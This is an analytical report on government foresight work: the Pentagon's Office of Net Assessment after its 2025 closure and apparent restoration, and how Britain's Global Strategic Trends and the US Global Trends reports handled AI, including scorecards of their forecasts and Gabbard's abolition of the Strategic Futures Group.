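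In the June 2026 edition of the Pentagon's list of senior officials, the Office of the Secretary of War named no current director of net assessment. The chapter on principal staff assistants covers the Defense Innovation Unit and the Strategic Capabilities Office but not net assessment. This suggests that the head of the restored office lost the status of principal staff assistant in the downgrade, though the compilers warn that the list is not comprehensive.

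In the August 2026 edition of the list (Department of Defense, 2026), historians still file the director's post under "Former and Disestablished Positions". They record that Hegseth abolished both the office and the post on 13 March 2025, and they mention no restoration. A reader with only this document would conclude that the office no longer exists.

The same chapter contains a reason to doubt that conclusion. On 16 October 2025, eight days before the Post's article, Hegseth signed a memo removing principal staff assistant status from the official responsible for privacy, civil liberties and transparency. The historians moved that post into the chapter too, although they say Hegseth had only demoted it. He may have downgraded net assessment in the same round of changes, but the only evidence is the dates.

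The historians usually record when a post is restored. For example, their entry for the assistant secretary for international security policy shows that the Pentagon abolished the job in 1998, re-established it in 2001 and abolished it again in 2006. They had also taken account of the memo of 16 October by the August edition, so they had probably had time to hear about net assessment. Most likely, Hegseth restored the office but not the old post of director, and whoever runs it now is too junior for the list.

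If so, it matters who reads the office's papers first. If the head now reports through someone else, that is the arrangement Congress tried to rule out with section 904, the 2014 law that reversed Hagel's reorganisation. But lower standing could also mean something milder, such as a less senior director who can still send papers straight to Hegseth.

### The budget

The best official evidence that the Office of the Director of Net Assessment (ODNA) still exists is a 2027 budget request for "ODNA Technology and Resource Analysis". The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), which lists the Pentagon's research and development spending line by line, shows $2.903 million for this entry in 2025, $3.461 million enacted for 2026 and $3.264 million requested for 2027.

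The 2025 figure is weak evidence that anyone was working, because that fiscal year began in October 2024 and the office was open for more than five months of it. It could have committed the money before Hegseth closed it. The request for 2027 is better evidence, because Pentagon officials made it in April 2026, about six months after the reported restoration. Officials do drop budget lines of this size when they no longer want them. For example, a programme called "Social Sciences for Environmental Security" had $3.783 million in 2025 and has nothing for 2026 or 2027.

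The latest figures for this line are slightly above its earlier average, before adjusting for inflation. It received about $23.5 million between 2016 and 2024, or roughly $2.9 million a year on average over the eight years in which it was funded. Any large cut must therefore have been made elsewhere.

The R-1 never included most of the office's money, because it covers only the research and development accounts. The New York Times put the office's total cost at $10 million to $20 million a year. In a 2025 article on the website of the think tank CNAS, Krepinevich put the research budget alone at roughly $20 million, which he called "budget dust". That is about six times the R-1 line, so if he was right, the office must have bought most of its studies through the Pentagon's operating accounts.

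Suppose the old office cost $15 million a year, with $3 million from the R-1 line and $12 million from operating accounts. Hegseth could have cut the office's budget by 40% by halving the operating money, and the R-1 figure, the only one that is easy to find, would not have changed. A separate budget line, which Congress left out of the 2014 law, would have prevented this uncertainty.

### What Congress did

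Section 904 required Hegseth to maintain an independent organisation for net assessment. He seems not to have done so in the summer of 2025, since he had reassigned the office's staff and cancelled its contracts. He could have answered that he was rebuilding the office and that the law sets no time limit for doing so.

In 2014 Congress took about a year to overturn Hagel's decision. Circumstances were less favourable to the office this time. Randy Forbes, who had led the resistance in the House, had left Congress years earlier, and Marshall, whose admirers had written many of the letters, had died in 2019. Chuck Grassley, the senator who knew most about the office, welcomed the closure.

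The senators who write the annual defence bill had an opportunity to respond in June 2026. In the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the part on the Pentagon's organisation has sections on the Economic Defense Unit, responsibility for cyber matters and a new command for robotic systems. Another section concerns the independence of a small body, *Stars and Stripes*, the newspaper for American troops. None of the headings mentions net assessment, and they give no sign of an open fight like the one Forbes and his allies started in 2013. However, a provision on net assessment could still be inside a section with a broader title, and the House can propose its own.

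### Was it about money or priorities?

In the official explanation, Parnell said the closure would concentrate resources on "the most pressing national security challenges" while preserving "accountability and efficiency". Grassley put the saving at more than $20 million a year. The real saving was probably smaller, even before the restoration. Hegseth moved the staff to other jobs and the Pentagon still had to pay them, so it could save only on contracts and running costs.

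The sum was also small compared with Hegseth's other savings. Two months later he said that cutting the Pentagon's weapons-testing office would save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025). The department as a whole was not getting poorer either. It requested $343.7 billion for research and development for 2027, 63% more than the total for 2026. Hagel, by contrast, had to find large automatic cuts when he considered closing the office. Hegseth did not need the money, though he may have wanted to show that he was careful with it.

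The other half of the official explanation, alignment with the Secretary's priorities, is more plausible but vaguer. The office's subjects were still current. It had been warning about China since the 1990s, and according to its 2016 study, cheap robots would erode the value of expensive weapons. The Department of War has requested $54.6 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group for 2027, up from $226 million in 2026. A Secretary interested in autonomous weapons had good reason to want the office's work on them.

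Hegseth may instead have objected to the office's long time horizon. He may also prefer units that take action to units that write papers. The 2027 budget request includes $266 million for the Economic Defense Unit, whose director is on the June 2026 list of key officials. That is about 80 times the net assessment line.

Hegseth may instead have objected to the people in the office. James Baker had been director for almost ten years, and the historians' list gives the day of the memo as the end of his tenure. Hegseth could have appointed a new director and kept the office open, as Carter did when he chose Baker in 2015. Closing it allowed him to replace everybody at once, which makes sense only if he thought the problem extended beyond the director.

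### Was it about the contracts or about Halper?

The contracts are one reason he might have thought so. On 7 February 2025 Grassley wrote to Hegseth to ask whether the office was still necessary, what net assessments it had produced since 2007 and what contracts it had signed in the past decade. He said he was concerned that the office was "not performing its mission for the taxpayer" and had wasted money. Hegseth closed the office 34 days later and cancelled all its contracts.

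This timing is the strongest evidence for any of the explanations, because Hegseth decided to abolish the office soon after Grassley, a powerful senator from his own party, asked whether it should exist. But abolishing the office did not fit the complaint very well. The inspector general had found late paperwork, unsupported bills and missing records, which were mostly administrative problems. The auditors had also found that the office's newer files were better than its older ones. Hegseth could have cancelled only the doubtful contracts, but he also reassigned the analysts, who could have produced the net assessments that Grassley said were missing.

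Some of Hegseth's supporters saw the closure as retribution. *Hegseth Guts Pentagon Office That Gifted Lucrative Contracts* (2025), published by the conservative website *The Federalist*, connected it to Stefan Halper, the contractor who had also been an FBI informant, and described him as a key player in "the Russia collusion hoax". Trump's allies did hold this grievance, and Baker, who had approved Halper's last and largest contract, still ran the office in March 2025.

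But the article shows only how one outlet interpreted Hegseth's decision. Parnell's statement gave only the official reasons, and Breaking Defense's account of the memo does not mention Halper. The contract had been public since 2018, and Trump's first administration left the office open for more than two years after that. If Halper was the reason, Hegseth was punishing the office for something that Trump's earlier defence secretaries had been willing to overlook. That is possible, because the second administration was more hostile to officials it blamed for the Russia inquiry, but there is little public evidence for it.

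### Did Hegseth dislike independent advice?

Critics of the closure had a simpler explanation, that Hegseth did not want people in the Pentagon whose job was to tell him he was wrong. Later evidence gives this some support. He cut the weapons-testing office, which reports when new weapons do not work, and demoted the official who handled civil liberties and the oversight of intelligence work. When he restored net assessment, he appears not to have restored the standing that had protected it.

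However, Hegseth does not object to all outside advice, since he appointed a new Defense Policy Board in June 2026. The board exists to give senior leaders independent advice. Its chairman is Robert Lighthizer, Trump's former trade representative, and its members include the investor Marc Andreessen, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon announces new Defense Policy Board chaired by Robert Lighthizer* (2026).

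The board is weak evidence against the critics, though. Hegseth chose all fifteen members, and they are prominent people with other careers, so they can't spend six years comparing Chinese submarines with the American forces that hunt them. A Secretary who disliked unwelcome findings could be comfortable with such a board. The office's staff, by contrast, had the right to demand information from the armed services and, under Marshall and Baker, usually outlasted the Secretary they worked for.

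"Alignment" and "dislike of independent advice" may describe the same motive. An independent office is useful partly because it studies things that the Secretary has not made a priority. Hegseth could sincerely have believed that he was fixing an office that had drifted away from its job, while his critics could correctly point out that he was removing its freedom to study other things. Grassley's letter probably gave him the occasion to act, but the wish for an office that he controlled explains more of what he did afterwards than savings or Halper do. It explains both the removal of all the staff in March and the office's lower standing in October.

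A copy of the new charter would help to settle whether the critics were right about the motive. They were mostly wrong if the head of the restored office can choose its subjects and write to the Secretary without anyone's approval, and mostly right if an under secretary approves the research programme.

The closure also fits Krepinevich's argument that new Secretaries pose the greatest danger to the office. But he published that argument within weeks of the closure, and presumably because of it, so the argument can't count as a successful prediction.

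### Have the critics' predictions come true?

In the RSIS commentary of 1 April 2025, Yang Zi predicted that the closure would push the Pentagon towards short-term priorities and weaken its analysis of Chinese strategy. Yang also expected the closure to strengthen China's position in a future confrontation and raise the risk of miscalculation and escalation. Krepinevich warned that sound assessments of new threats would be "especially vital" in the years ahead, and urged the Pentagon to reconsider.

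The Pentagon promised in March to rebuild the office, and by October it had done so, at least in name. Commentators who wrote as if the office had gone for good were mistaken, although they had reason to be sceptical because nobody had yet written the plan for rebuilding it.

Yang's forecast about short-term work is harder to judge. The plans for the office's R-1 line in 2025 and 2026 included revolutionary advances in biology, a topic far from daily business. But these were plans in a budget document, not studies, and officials may have carried over the wording from earlier years. Someone with a security clearance could test the forecast in an afternoon by comparing the titles of the office's studies from 2024 and 2026.

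Many other people in the American government study China, so the closure did not leave the Pentagon ignorant of Chinese strategy. The Senate's bill would extend an annual report on China's military power and require a yearly assessment of how much certain AI chips contribute to that power. A separate section calls for an analysis of the forces the United States would need in different wars. Judging by their titles, these studies cover China and American forces separately. Marshall's office existed to compare the two, and if Yang is right about weaker analysis, the weakness will appear in this comparison.

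The effect of the seven-month gap in the office's work may not appear for some time. Baker's office took six to eight years to complete a full net assessment, so one that it began in 2024 might not have reached a Secretary until 2030 or later, and nobody will miss it yet. Hegseth also went without the office's short memos to the Secretary for those seven months. This suggests he had not been relying on them, because he would have noticed their absence almost at once.

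The prediction about miscalculation can't be checked on this evidence. Suppose the chance of a serious clash with China in any year was 1%, and closing the office doubled it to 2%. That would be a terrible result for a saving of $20 million, but the chance of a quiet first year would fall only from 99% to 98%. A quiet year is therefore almost no evidence about whether Yang was right. A single crisis would not be much better evidence, because historians would have to work out what the old office would have written and whether Hegseth would have read it.

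## How has Britain's Global Strategic Trends treated AI?

*Global Strategic Trends* (GST) is public, unlike most of the Office of Net Assessment's work. The seventh edition, published in September 2024, includes AI in one of its 22 main trends. It treats AI as a useful tool, a weapon and a cause of economic change, but none of its five alternative futures depends on AI.

### How the team makes an edition

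The futures team of the Ministry of Defence's think tank wrote the seventh edition. British officers and civil servants worked with colleagues on loan from Australia, Brazil, Finland, Germany and Sweden. The team divided the world into nine regions and five shared spaces, such as the oceans and cyberspace, and gave each topic to a small group. The groups gathered statistics, ran workshops and surveys, and met people from 40 countries in person or online. By the ministry's count, they had contact with 47 academic institutions and more than 10,000 people. They also used AI to review published research and tested large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, and always checked the results themselves.

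The team then looked for trends that appeared across the regions and grouped them under six drivers of change, one of which is "technological advances and connectivity". It rated each trend by its likely impact on global security and how uncertain it was, and acknowledged that these ratings were subjective. It also worked out which trends affect which others. For example, East Asian countries with ageing populations may turn to automation to make up for a shortage of workers.

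The last step was to write the alternative futures. For the sixth edition, the team had asked whether states still hold most of the power, and whether the powerful mostly cooperate or compete. Combining the answers gave four possible worlds. The seventh edition adds five "pathways", each with a short story and a list of warning signs. In one, climate disasters and a new pandemic push states to work together. In another, China builds a rival world order.

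According to slides by the UK Ministry of Defence (2016), GST is meant to provide the background for a narrower study of where and how British forces may have to operate, and for concepts such as the Future Maritime Operating Concept. A finding about AI may therefore pass through several other teams before it affects the design of a ship.

### AI in successive editions

The ministry's descriptions of each edition give a rough idea of how important its authors thought technology was.

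The third edition, the UK Ministry of Defence's *The DCDC Global Strategic Trends Programme 2007-2036* (2007), came out under Rear Admiral Chris Parry. A 2008 blog post with the same title quotes its forecast of a chip wired into the user's brain. The post also quotes a warning that technology could develop faster than regulation, and that states and companies competing for advantage would make the problem worse. The warning was about technology in general, but it describes AI development in the 2020s well.

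The UK Ministry of Defence's summary of the fourth edition lists five forces that would transform the world, none of them technological. The ministry's *MOD identifies future strategic trends*, on the launch of the fifth edition, includes automation in its list of topics. While the sixth edition was being prepared, the Centre for Policy Futures at the University of Queensland reported that AI had become one of the edition's emerging themes, mainly because of AI's effect on jobs.

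| Edition | Looks ahead to | AI, or the nearest subject to it | Main role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third, 2007 | 2036 | "an implantable information chip could be developed" by 2035 | Tool |
| Fourth, 2010 | 2040 | Summary lists climate, inequality, population, resources and the balance of power | Not a headline subject |
| Fifth, 2014 | 2045 | "automation" is one of seven example topics | Economic force |
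| Sixth, 2018 | Mid-century | AI is "coming of age" and "many mid-skilled jobs are being automated" | Economic force |
| Seventh, 2024 | 2055 | Societies will become "increasingly automated and artificial intelligence-dependent" | Tool, weapon and economic force |

### What the seventh edition contains

The seventh edition's section on AI takes up about three and a half of its roughly 450 pages. AI also appears in many other chapters, including those on finance, health, transport and war. The AI section covers biased algorithms, AI that runs on phones and other devices, faked videos and the digital revival of dead film stars. Its examples of current technology are ChatGPT and Bard, which Google had renamed Gemini seven months before publication.

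Global Strategic Trends discusses AI as a weapon mostly in combination with something else. It expects AI to speed up military decisions, strengthen cyberattacks and, together with biotechnology, create "novel opportunities to cause immense destruction". It also warns that AI could flood commanders with false information.

The economics chapter of Global Strategic Trends comes closest to discussing transformative AI. It says that in extreme cases, the only people left in a business might be its investors, anyone the law requires, and workers too cheap to replace. An economy of such businesses would differ from today's at least as much as today's differs from the one before the industrial revolution. But Global Strategic Trends gives the idea only one sentence, and does not discuss who would hold power in a country with such an economy, or what would happen to its tax revenue or its army.

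The same chapter mentions human-level AI, citing an estimate of a 50% chance that machines will outperform people "at every task within 45 years". The estimate comes from a survey of AI researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues conducted in 2016 and published in a journal in 2018. Forty-five years from the survey is 2061, just after the period that GST covers. When Grace and colleagues repeated the survey in 2023, the 50% date was 2047. They released that result in January 2024, eight months before the ministry published the seventh edition. Such surveys are weak evidence, because the answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. But if GST was going to cite one, it could have cited the newer survey, which implied that human-level AI was more likely than not within GST's time frame.

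The AI section of Global Strategic Trends does not discuss whether people could lose control of AI systems. It mentions AI that can "self-code or self-develop", which is where many researchers think the danger would begin, but the first consequence it gives is better computer games. Near the end, Global Strategic Trends warns that unrestricted competition to develop AI could create "new risks with far-reaching global consequences", and suggests that countries may need to cooperate on safety. It presents this as something that could become pressing in future, although Britain had already hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, which both the United States and China attended.

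AI systems are also missing from the summary's list of those who will hold power in 2055, which does include companies, crime networks, cities, very rich individuals and religious leaders. The omission was defensible in 2024, when chatbots mostly answered questions, but it looks worse in late 2026, when AI agents carry out long tasks with little supervision.

### How the claims look in late 2026

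Most of the seventh edition's statements about AI use "could" or "may" and have no date. The table covers those specific enough to discuss.

| Claim in the seventh edition | Position in late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AI will probably surpass people on "image-based tasks" by 2030 | True of some tasks and not of others | Too vague to fail |
| AI and automation could add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030 | Not due, and nobody can observe the economy without AI | Too vague to fail |
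| AI that writes its own code is "not an implausible development" in the longer term | AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies | Right, but expected too late |
| Language software may be helping to break down language barriers by 2055 | Free translation apps did this before 2024 | Right, but expected decades too late |
| Faked videos could become indistinguishable from reality | Convincing fakes are common | Right, with no date |
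| Machines will do routine work and leave "creative or strategic decisions" to people | AI does some creative work at expert level | Partly wrong already |
| Robotaxis and similar services rise from 1% of travel in 2022 to 8% in 2035 | Not due | Testable |

The claim about images shows how a date can make a forecast look more precise than it is. In 2015 software made fewer mistakes than a human volunteer on a well-known test of labelling photographs. If the claim refers to that kind of task, it had come true nine years before it was published. If it covers every job that involves looking at something, it could easily still be false in 2030. The footnote does not clarify which is meant, because it cites a news story about GPT-3, an early language model, matching students on reasoning problems.

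*Global Strategic Trends* made a more serious mistake in its caution about self-coding AI. AI does not yet improve itself without people, but it already speeds up AI research. METR, which tests AI models, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. The "longer term" in *Global Strategic Trends* turned out to be about two years. The faked videos it described had also arrived before it was published. Early in 2024 an employee in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call with colleagues who turned out to be fakes.

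The belief that people will keep the creative work appears in both the economics and technology chapters, and both cite a 2018 article by the consultancy McKinsey. This belief conflicts with the 50% estimate on the same page, since a machine that outperforms people at every task also outperforms them at creative ones. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that the mathematician Paul Erdős had proposed in 1946, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). Mathematicians had failed to settle the conjecture for 80 years, so disproving it is creative work by any normal standard.

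However, AI is still well short of outperforming people at every task. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its staff on any task.

The military warnings have held up better. *Global Strategic Trends* said that AI might help make a cyberattack devastating. In December 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The test had no active defenders and the models' safeguards were off, so it does not show that they could do the same to a well-guarded power grid, but the danger described in *Global Strategic Trends* is clearly growing.

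The third edition's forecast of a brain chip is the oldest dated claim in the comparison. In 2004, surgeons implanted an experimental chip in a paralysed American, which let him move a computer cursor by thinking. Read loosely, the forecast had come true three years before the ministry published it, but if it means a chip that feeds information to an ordinary user, it could still come true by 2035.

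### Why the seventh edition was behind

The edition's bibliography suggests one reason. It lists 40 background papers, 36 of them dated 2022 or earlier. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so most of this research was finished before AI became a subject every government had to think about. None of the 40 titles mentions AI. The closest are a 2021 paper on the future of work by the economist Daniel Susskind, a 2021 paper on inequality and automation, and a 2023 paper on information technology. Five papers have Russia in the title. Postgraduate interns wrote 16 of the 40.

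The acknowledgements, which are incomplete, list three people from Microsoft but nobody from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. They also list the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, where the government's own AI safety researchers worked. The team therefore had access to people who knew the subject, but little of their knowledge reached the AI section.

A method that relies on thousands of interviews and dozens of visits is slow. The delay hardly matters for population or sea levels, where a figure from 2021 is still useful in 2024, but much of the evidence on AI became obsolete in those three years.

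### Is it fair to score the series at all?

The stated aim of Global Strategic Trends is to reduce bias and surprise and to help readers prepare for several futures. The UK Ministry of Defence says the programme is based on "the premise that predicting the future is impossible" and describes its scenarios as hypothetical, so it would be unreasonable to criticise the programme because one of them had not happened.

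This is a good defence of the scenarios but a poor one of the trends. All 22 trends contain the word "will". For example, Global Strategic Trends states that geopolitical competition "will lead to a slowdown in global trade" and that inequalities "will increase". The trends are predictions, and the report could have given each one a probability and a measure without claiming to know the future.

The scenarios should be judged differently, by whether they made readers consider possibilities they would otherwise have ignored. They did not do this for AI. The five pathways have 41 warning signs in total, of which three concern the regulation or technical standards of technology in general and none mentions AI. The section on "big questions" covers whether computer chips will keep improving at their old rate and how far the physical and virtual worlds will blur, but not what happens if machines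 become better than people at most work.

Suppose a planner wants to know whether Britain should order a warship that will need a crew of 200 until 2060. The pathways would help the planner think about who the enemy might be and whether allies would help, but none of the pathways would prompt the planner to ask whether software could run most of the ship by 2040, or whether an enemy with better AI could make the ship useless.

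A sixth pathway, in which one country or company gains a long lead in AI, would have fitted the same format. The pathways describe the world order, and AI can play a part in any of them. The same is true of climate change, yet Global Strategic Trends made it a driving force of the first pathway.

### Influence on defence reviews and AI policy

The ministry has always presented GST as influential. In 2007 Parry wrote that the programme "informs the development of the United Kingdom's Defence Policy". At the launch of the fifth edition, a minister said that earlier editions had informed the national security strategy. The ministry says early findings from the seventh contributed to the 2023 update of the Integrated Review, the government's statement of foreign and defence policy.

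None of these statements identifies a decision that would have been different without GST. "Informed" could mean that a trend changed the budget, or only that the introduction repeats a paragraph from GST. The statements also come from people with a reason to make the series look useful.

GST's clearest chance to influence policy was the Strategic Defence Review of June 2025. The ministry had promised that the seventh edition would be "an important body of evidence" for the review. The review called for British forces to use much more AI and many more autonomous weapons, which fits what GST had predicted. But by then the ministry had watched more than three years of drone warfare in Ukraine, and could have reached the same conclusion without a report looking ahead to 2055.

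Other parts of the government were ahead on AI policy. Britain's National AI Strategy of 2021 stated that the government took seriously the long-term risk of AGI whose goals did not match human ones. The government then hosted the Bletchley Park summit and set up an institute to test advanced models. The seventh edition appeared too late to have influenced any of this, though an earlier edition may have played some part. The seventh edition does not seem to have drawn on this work either. Its section on AI has 24 footnotes, and none of them cites a British government document.

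Some of the seventh edition's influence may be hidden from the public, because a series of follow-up papers were planned on what it means for defence, some of them classified. One public follow-up, on the Nordic countries, appeared on the UK Ministry of Defence's list of announcements, which suggests that allies found the work useful. A classified paper on AI could have corrected many of the faults in the public text.

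The futures team survived the reorganisations of 2024 and 2025. The ministry updated the seventh edition's web page in September 2025, but by January 2026 it had not announced an eighth edition. The Foresight Projects blog's *Are you ready for the trends that will shape tomorrow* (2018) described a four-year cycle, but the seventh edition took six years. An interval of four to six years would put the next edition between 2028 and 2030. The team could update its analysis of AI sooner in a follow-up paper, which it can publish without first repeating its global study.

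## How did the US Global Trends reports treat AI, and what became of them?

The US National Intelligence Council paid more attention to AI in each of the last three editions of *Global Trends*. In 2012 it wrote about factory robots, and in 2021 it defined AGI. Like its British counterpart, it never built a scenario around AI. The 2025 edition would have been the first since OpenAI released ChatGPT, but Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, rejected the draft and abolished the group that wrote it.

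### Who wrote the reports, and how

The council published seven editions between 1997 and 2021, most within a few months of the start of a presidential term. The Nation's *Delusions of the US Intelligence Apparatus*, by a critic of the intelligence agencies, called the series a "modest exception" to their usual secrecy.

Mathew Burrows was the principal author of three editions of Global Trends between 2003 and 2013, according to Lawfare's *Mathew J. Burrows*. He had spent most of his career at the CIA and the State Department, and from 2007 he held the third most senior post on the council. He worked with a unit that began in 2005 as the Long Range Analysis Unit and had become the Strategic Futures Group by 2012, according to the Stimson Center's *Mathew Burrows*.

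The National Intelligence Council consulted widely. For the edition that looked ahead to 2025, a consultancy ran three workshops in the spring of 2008. The Long Term Strategy Group's *2025 Security Environment* took as its baseline a world in which wars between states kept becoming rarer and less important, which looked reasonable until Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. For the 2012 edition, the council held meetings in ten American states, took a draft to nearly 20 countries, and ran a public blog that drew readers from 167 countries. The 2017 edition drew on conversations with more than 2,500 people, according to Intelligence Community News' *National Intelligence Council releases Global Trends report*.

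Before starting on *Global Trends 2030* (2012), the National Intelligence Council asked academics to review its four earlier reports, and it printed their criticisms at the front of the new one. The Office of Net Assessment never did anything like this in public. The reviewers found that the council had usually been right about the direction of trends, such as China's rise and Russia's decline, but wrong about their speed, with a tendency towards "underestimation of the rates of change". They also wanted more on sudden crises and on the knock-on effects of each trend.

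### Factory robots in 2012

The 2012 edition covered disruptive technologies in more detail than earlier editions and gave them a separate section. The council talked to scientists at NASA and the Sandia and Oak Ridge laboratories, and to entrepreneurs in Silicon Valley. The report listed the effect of new technology as one of six "game-changers", the council's term for important questions whose answers it could not predict.

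Global Trends 2030 asked whether technological breakthroughs would come in time to boost productivity and solve the problems caused by population growth, rapid urbanisation and climate change. It expected robots and 3D printing to make rich countries more productive and relieve their labour shortages, but warned that these technologies could also make more low-skilled and semi-skilled factory workers redundant and widen inequality. Its discussion of computing was mostly about very large datasets and the danger of government surveillance.

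The council also listed eight "black swans", unlikely events that would cause enormous disruption. They included a pandemic, the collapse of the euro, a democratic China and a solar storm that knocks out electricity grids. None of them involved AI, a forgivable omission in December 2012. The present wave of AI research had started only two months earlier, when a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and few people outside the field had noticed.

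The pandemic entry was one of the list's best. The council described a new respiratory germ that spreads easily and could make millions of people suffer and die within six months. Covid-19 fitted this description fairly well eight years later, and most governments were still unprepared.

### Jobs in 2017, and a definition of AGI in 2021

By the next edition, *Global Trends: Paradox of Progress* (January 2017), AI had become a prominent subject, mainly as a threat to jobs. In the summary, the council warned that automation and AI "threaten to change industries faster" than economies can adjust. It added that this could prevent poor countries from growing richer in the usual way, by starting with cheap factory labour.

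This was a good summary of what economists were saying at the time, but the National Intelligence Council went no further in its three scenarios, Islands, Orbits and Communities. In Islands, countries turn inward; in Orbits, the great powers compete for spheres of influence; and in Communities, cities and companies take over some of national governments' work. AI could speed up any of the three, but none depends on it. Yet JASON completed its AGI study for the Pentagon that same month.

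The 2021 edition, which looked ahead to 2040, covered AI much more fully. The council expected AI to improve almost every part of life by then, including medicine, transport and education, and expected weapons to become more autonomous. It repeated an estimate that automation could eliminate 9% of existing jobs within 15 to 20 years and radically change about a third. The United States has roughly 160 million jobs, so that would mean eliminating about 14 million and radically changing more than 50 million.

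The council also described AGI as a possible future technology that might match or exceed human understanding and learning. In a short passage on threats to human survival, it listed "runaway AI" alongside engineered pandemics and nuclear war. It thought such events were improbable and expensive to prepare for, but worth some planning.

That was more than the British team wrote three years later about losing control of AI. But the council did not connect the passage to the rest of the report. Employers with access to AGI would have reason to replace far more than 9% of jobs, so the estimate only makes sense if AGI does not arrive by about 2040. The council could have said so, or given a second figure for a world with AGI. Its five scenarios don't describe such a world either. They depend on whether democracies recover, whether the United States and China find a way to coexist, whether the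 world splits into separate blocs and how governments respond to an environmental disaster.

### The claims in late 2026

Few of the claims about technology include a date, so the table uses the year each edition looked ahead to unless the council gave a different one.

| Claim | Edition and due date | Position in late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small groups will have precision weapons, cyber weapons and biological weapons capable of large-scale violence | 2012, for 2030 | Yemen's Houthis have attacked merchant ships with drones and missiles, but no group has carried out a comparable biological attack | Right about precision weapons |
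| Robots and 3D printing could make more low-skilled and semi-skilled factory workers redundant | 2012, for 2030 | AI has improved faster at writing and programming than at factory work | Looked at the wrong workers |
| Computing power and data storage are "becoming almost free" | 2012, already under way | Each calculation is cheaper, but AI companies spend tens of billions of dollars a year on computing | Right about price, misleading about cost |
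| AI and automation threaten to change industries faster than economies adjust | 2017, for 2035 | True of programming, and much less clear elsewhere | Too vague to fail |
| Automation could eliminate 9% of jobs and radically change a third | 2021, for 2036 to 2041 | Not due | Testable |
| AI will improve almost every part of life | 2021, for 2040 | People already use it in medicine, teaching and most office work | Probably right, and too cautious about the date |

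The 2012 claim about computing is the most instructive of these. The council correctly saw that the price of computing was falling, and seems to have concluded that computing would stop being scarce. But researchers found that AI systems kept improving when they used more computing power, so demand rose faster than the price fell. Governments came to compete over computing power, which matters a great deal to an intelligence agency. The reviewers had asked for analysis of knock-on effects like these.

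Their warning that things usually change faster than expected did not help much either, because analysts still had to work out which things would. The council knew that it had repeatedly underestimated how fast China was rising, and in 2012 it forecast that China would probably have the world's largest economy a few years before 2030. By 2025 the American economy was still about 50% larger than China's at market exchange rates, although China's was already larger after adjusting for its lower prices. So the council may have overcorrected on China while missing how fast AI would move.

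The growth in AI coverage between 2012 and 2021 mostly followed public discussion. The council wrote about jobs when economists were worried about jobs, and about threats to human survival after several well-known books on the subject. It kept up with outside experts' views, as one would expect from a method based on consulting them. To do better, the council would have had to side with a minority of those experts.

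### What Gabbard did in August 2025

Gabbard announced a reorganisation of her office, which she called ODNI 2.0, on 20 August 2025. In an accompanying fact sheet, ODNI said she was "eliminating" the Strategic Futures Group, though the press release, ODNI (2025), did not mention it. Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025) reported that she also named the group in a letter to staff that day. Neither document gives the group's last working day. Other closures overshadowed the news, and the end of *Global Trends* received wide attention only in late September, when the New York Times reported it.

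Money was not the main reason. ODNI gave an estimated annual saving for each of several other bodies that Gabbard was closing or shrinking, such as $40 million for the National Intelligence University and $7 million for a centre that tracked foreign influence campaigns. It gave no figure for the Strategic Futures Group. (The savings in staff were also smaller than advertised. ODNI promised a cut of "over 40%" in the press release and "nearly 50%" in the fact sheet, but by the numbers a senior official gave Axios, the office was shrinking from nearly 2,000 people to about 1,300, or by roughly 35%.)

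The official reason was political bias. ODNI accused "elements of the Intelligence Community's deep state" of using the group to promote a partisan agenda. Gabbard's team had reviewed the draft 2025 edition and concluded that it broke professional standards of analysis to promote an agenda that "ran counter to all of the current President's national security priorities".

Gabbard was also moving money away from long-range work. She told the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the intelligence agencies, to concentrate on near-term problems and stop investing in "long-term concepts that may or may not be relevant". This suggests the group might have struggled under her even if she had disliked nothing in its draft.

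### Was the draft political?

ODNI complained that the draft broke analytic standards and that it ran counter to the president's priorities, and treated these as a single complaint. Breaking analytic standards would be a real fault, and Gabbard could have shown it by quoting a few bad passages or naming the standards, but the fact sheet does neither. Running counter to the president's priorities is not a fault in a forecast. A president may want cheap oil, and analysts may still conclude that burning it will make parts of the world harder to live in. The intelligence community's standards require analysis to be independent of political considerations, so changing the draft's conclusions to suit the president would have broken them.

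Former officials told the New York Times that the likely problem was climate change, because the draft's warnings conflicted with the administration's support for fossil fuels. Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent* repeated their account and included a reply from Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's former National Security Adviser. Sullivan, who was hardly neutral, denied that the reports had ever followed a political agenda and called Gabbard's remarks about the staff "offensive and wrong". But the former officials' explanation is plausible, because climate change had been prominent in earlier editions, including those the council wrote before Biden took office.

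Paul Pillar, a former CIA analyst who had once served on the council, made a more careful defence in The National Interest's *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future*. He argued that the reports are further removed from current policy disputes than almost anything else the agencies produce, because they look so far ahead and describe problems without proposing solutions. This is a good reason to doubt that the council was campaigning for anyone, but a weaker reason to expect politicians to leave it alone. If the council writes that drought will drive millions of people from their homes by 2045, it makes some policies much harder to defend, even though it has recommended nothing.

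In *Under Trump, American Grand Strategy Is Flying Blind*, the political scientist Drezner (2025) treated the cancellation as part of a wider failure to think about the future. His opening examples were Russian aircraft and drones that had recently crossed into Estonia and Poland. Although a report on the 2040s would not have stopped those drones, a government that had taken drone warfare seriously ten years earlier might have had cheaper ways to shoot them down.

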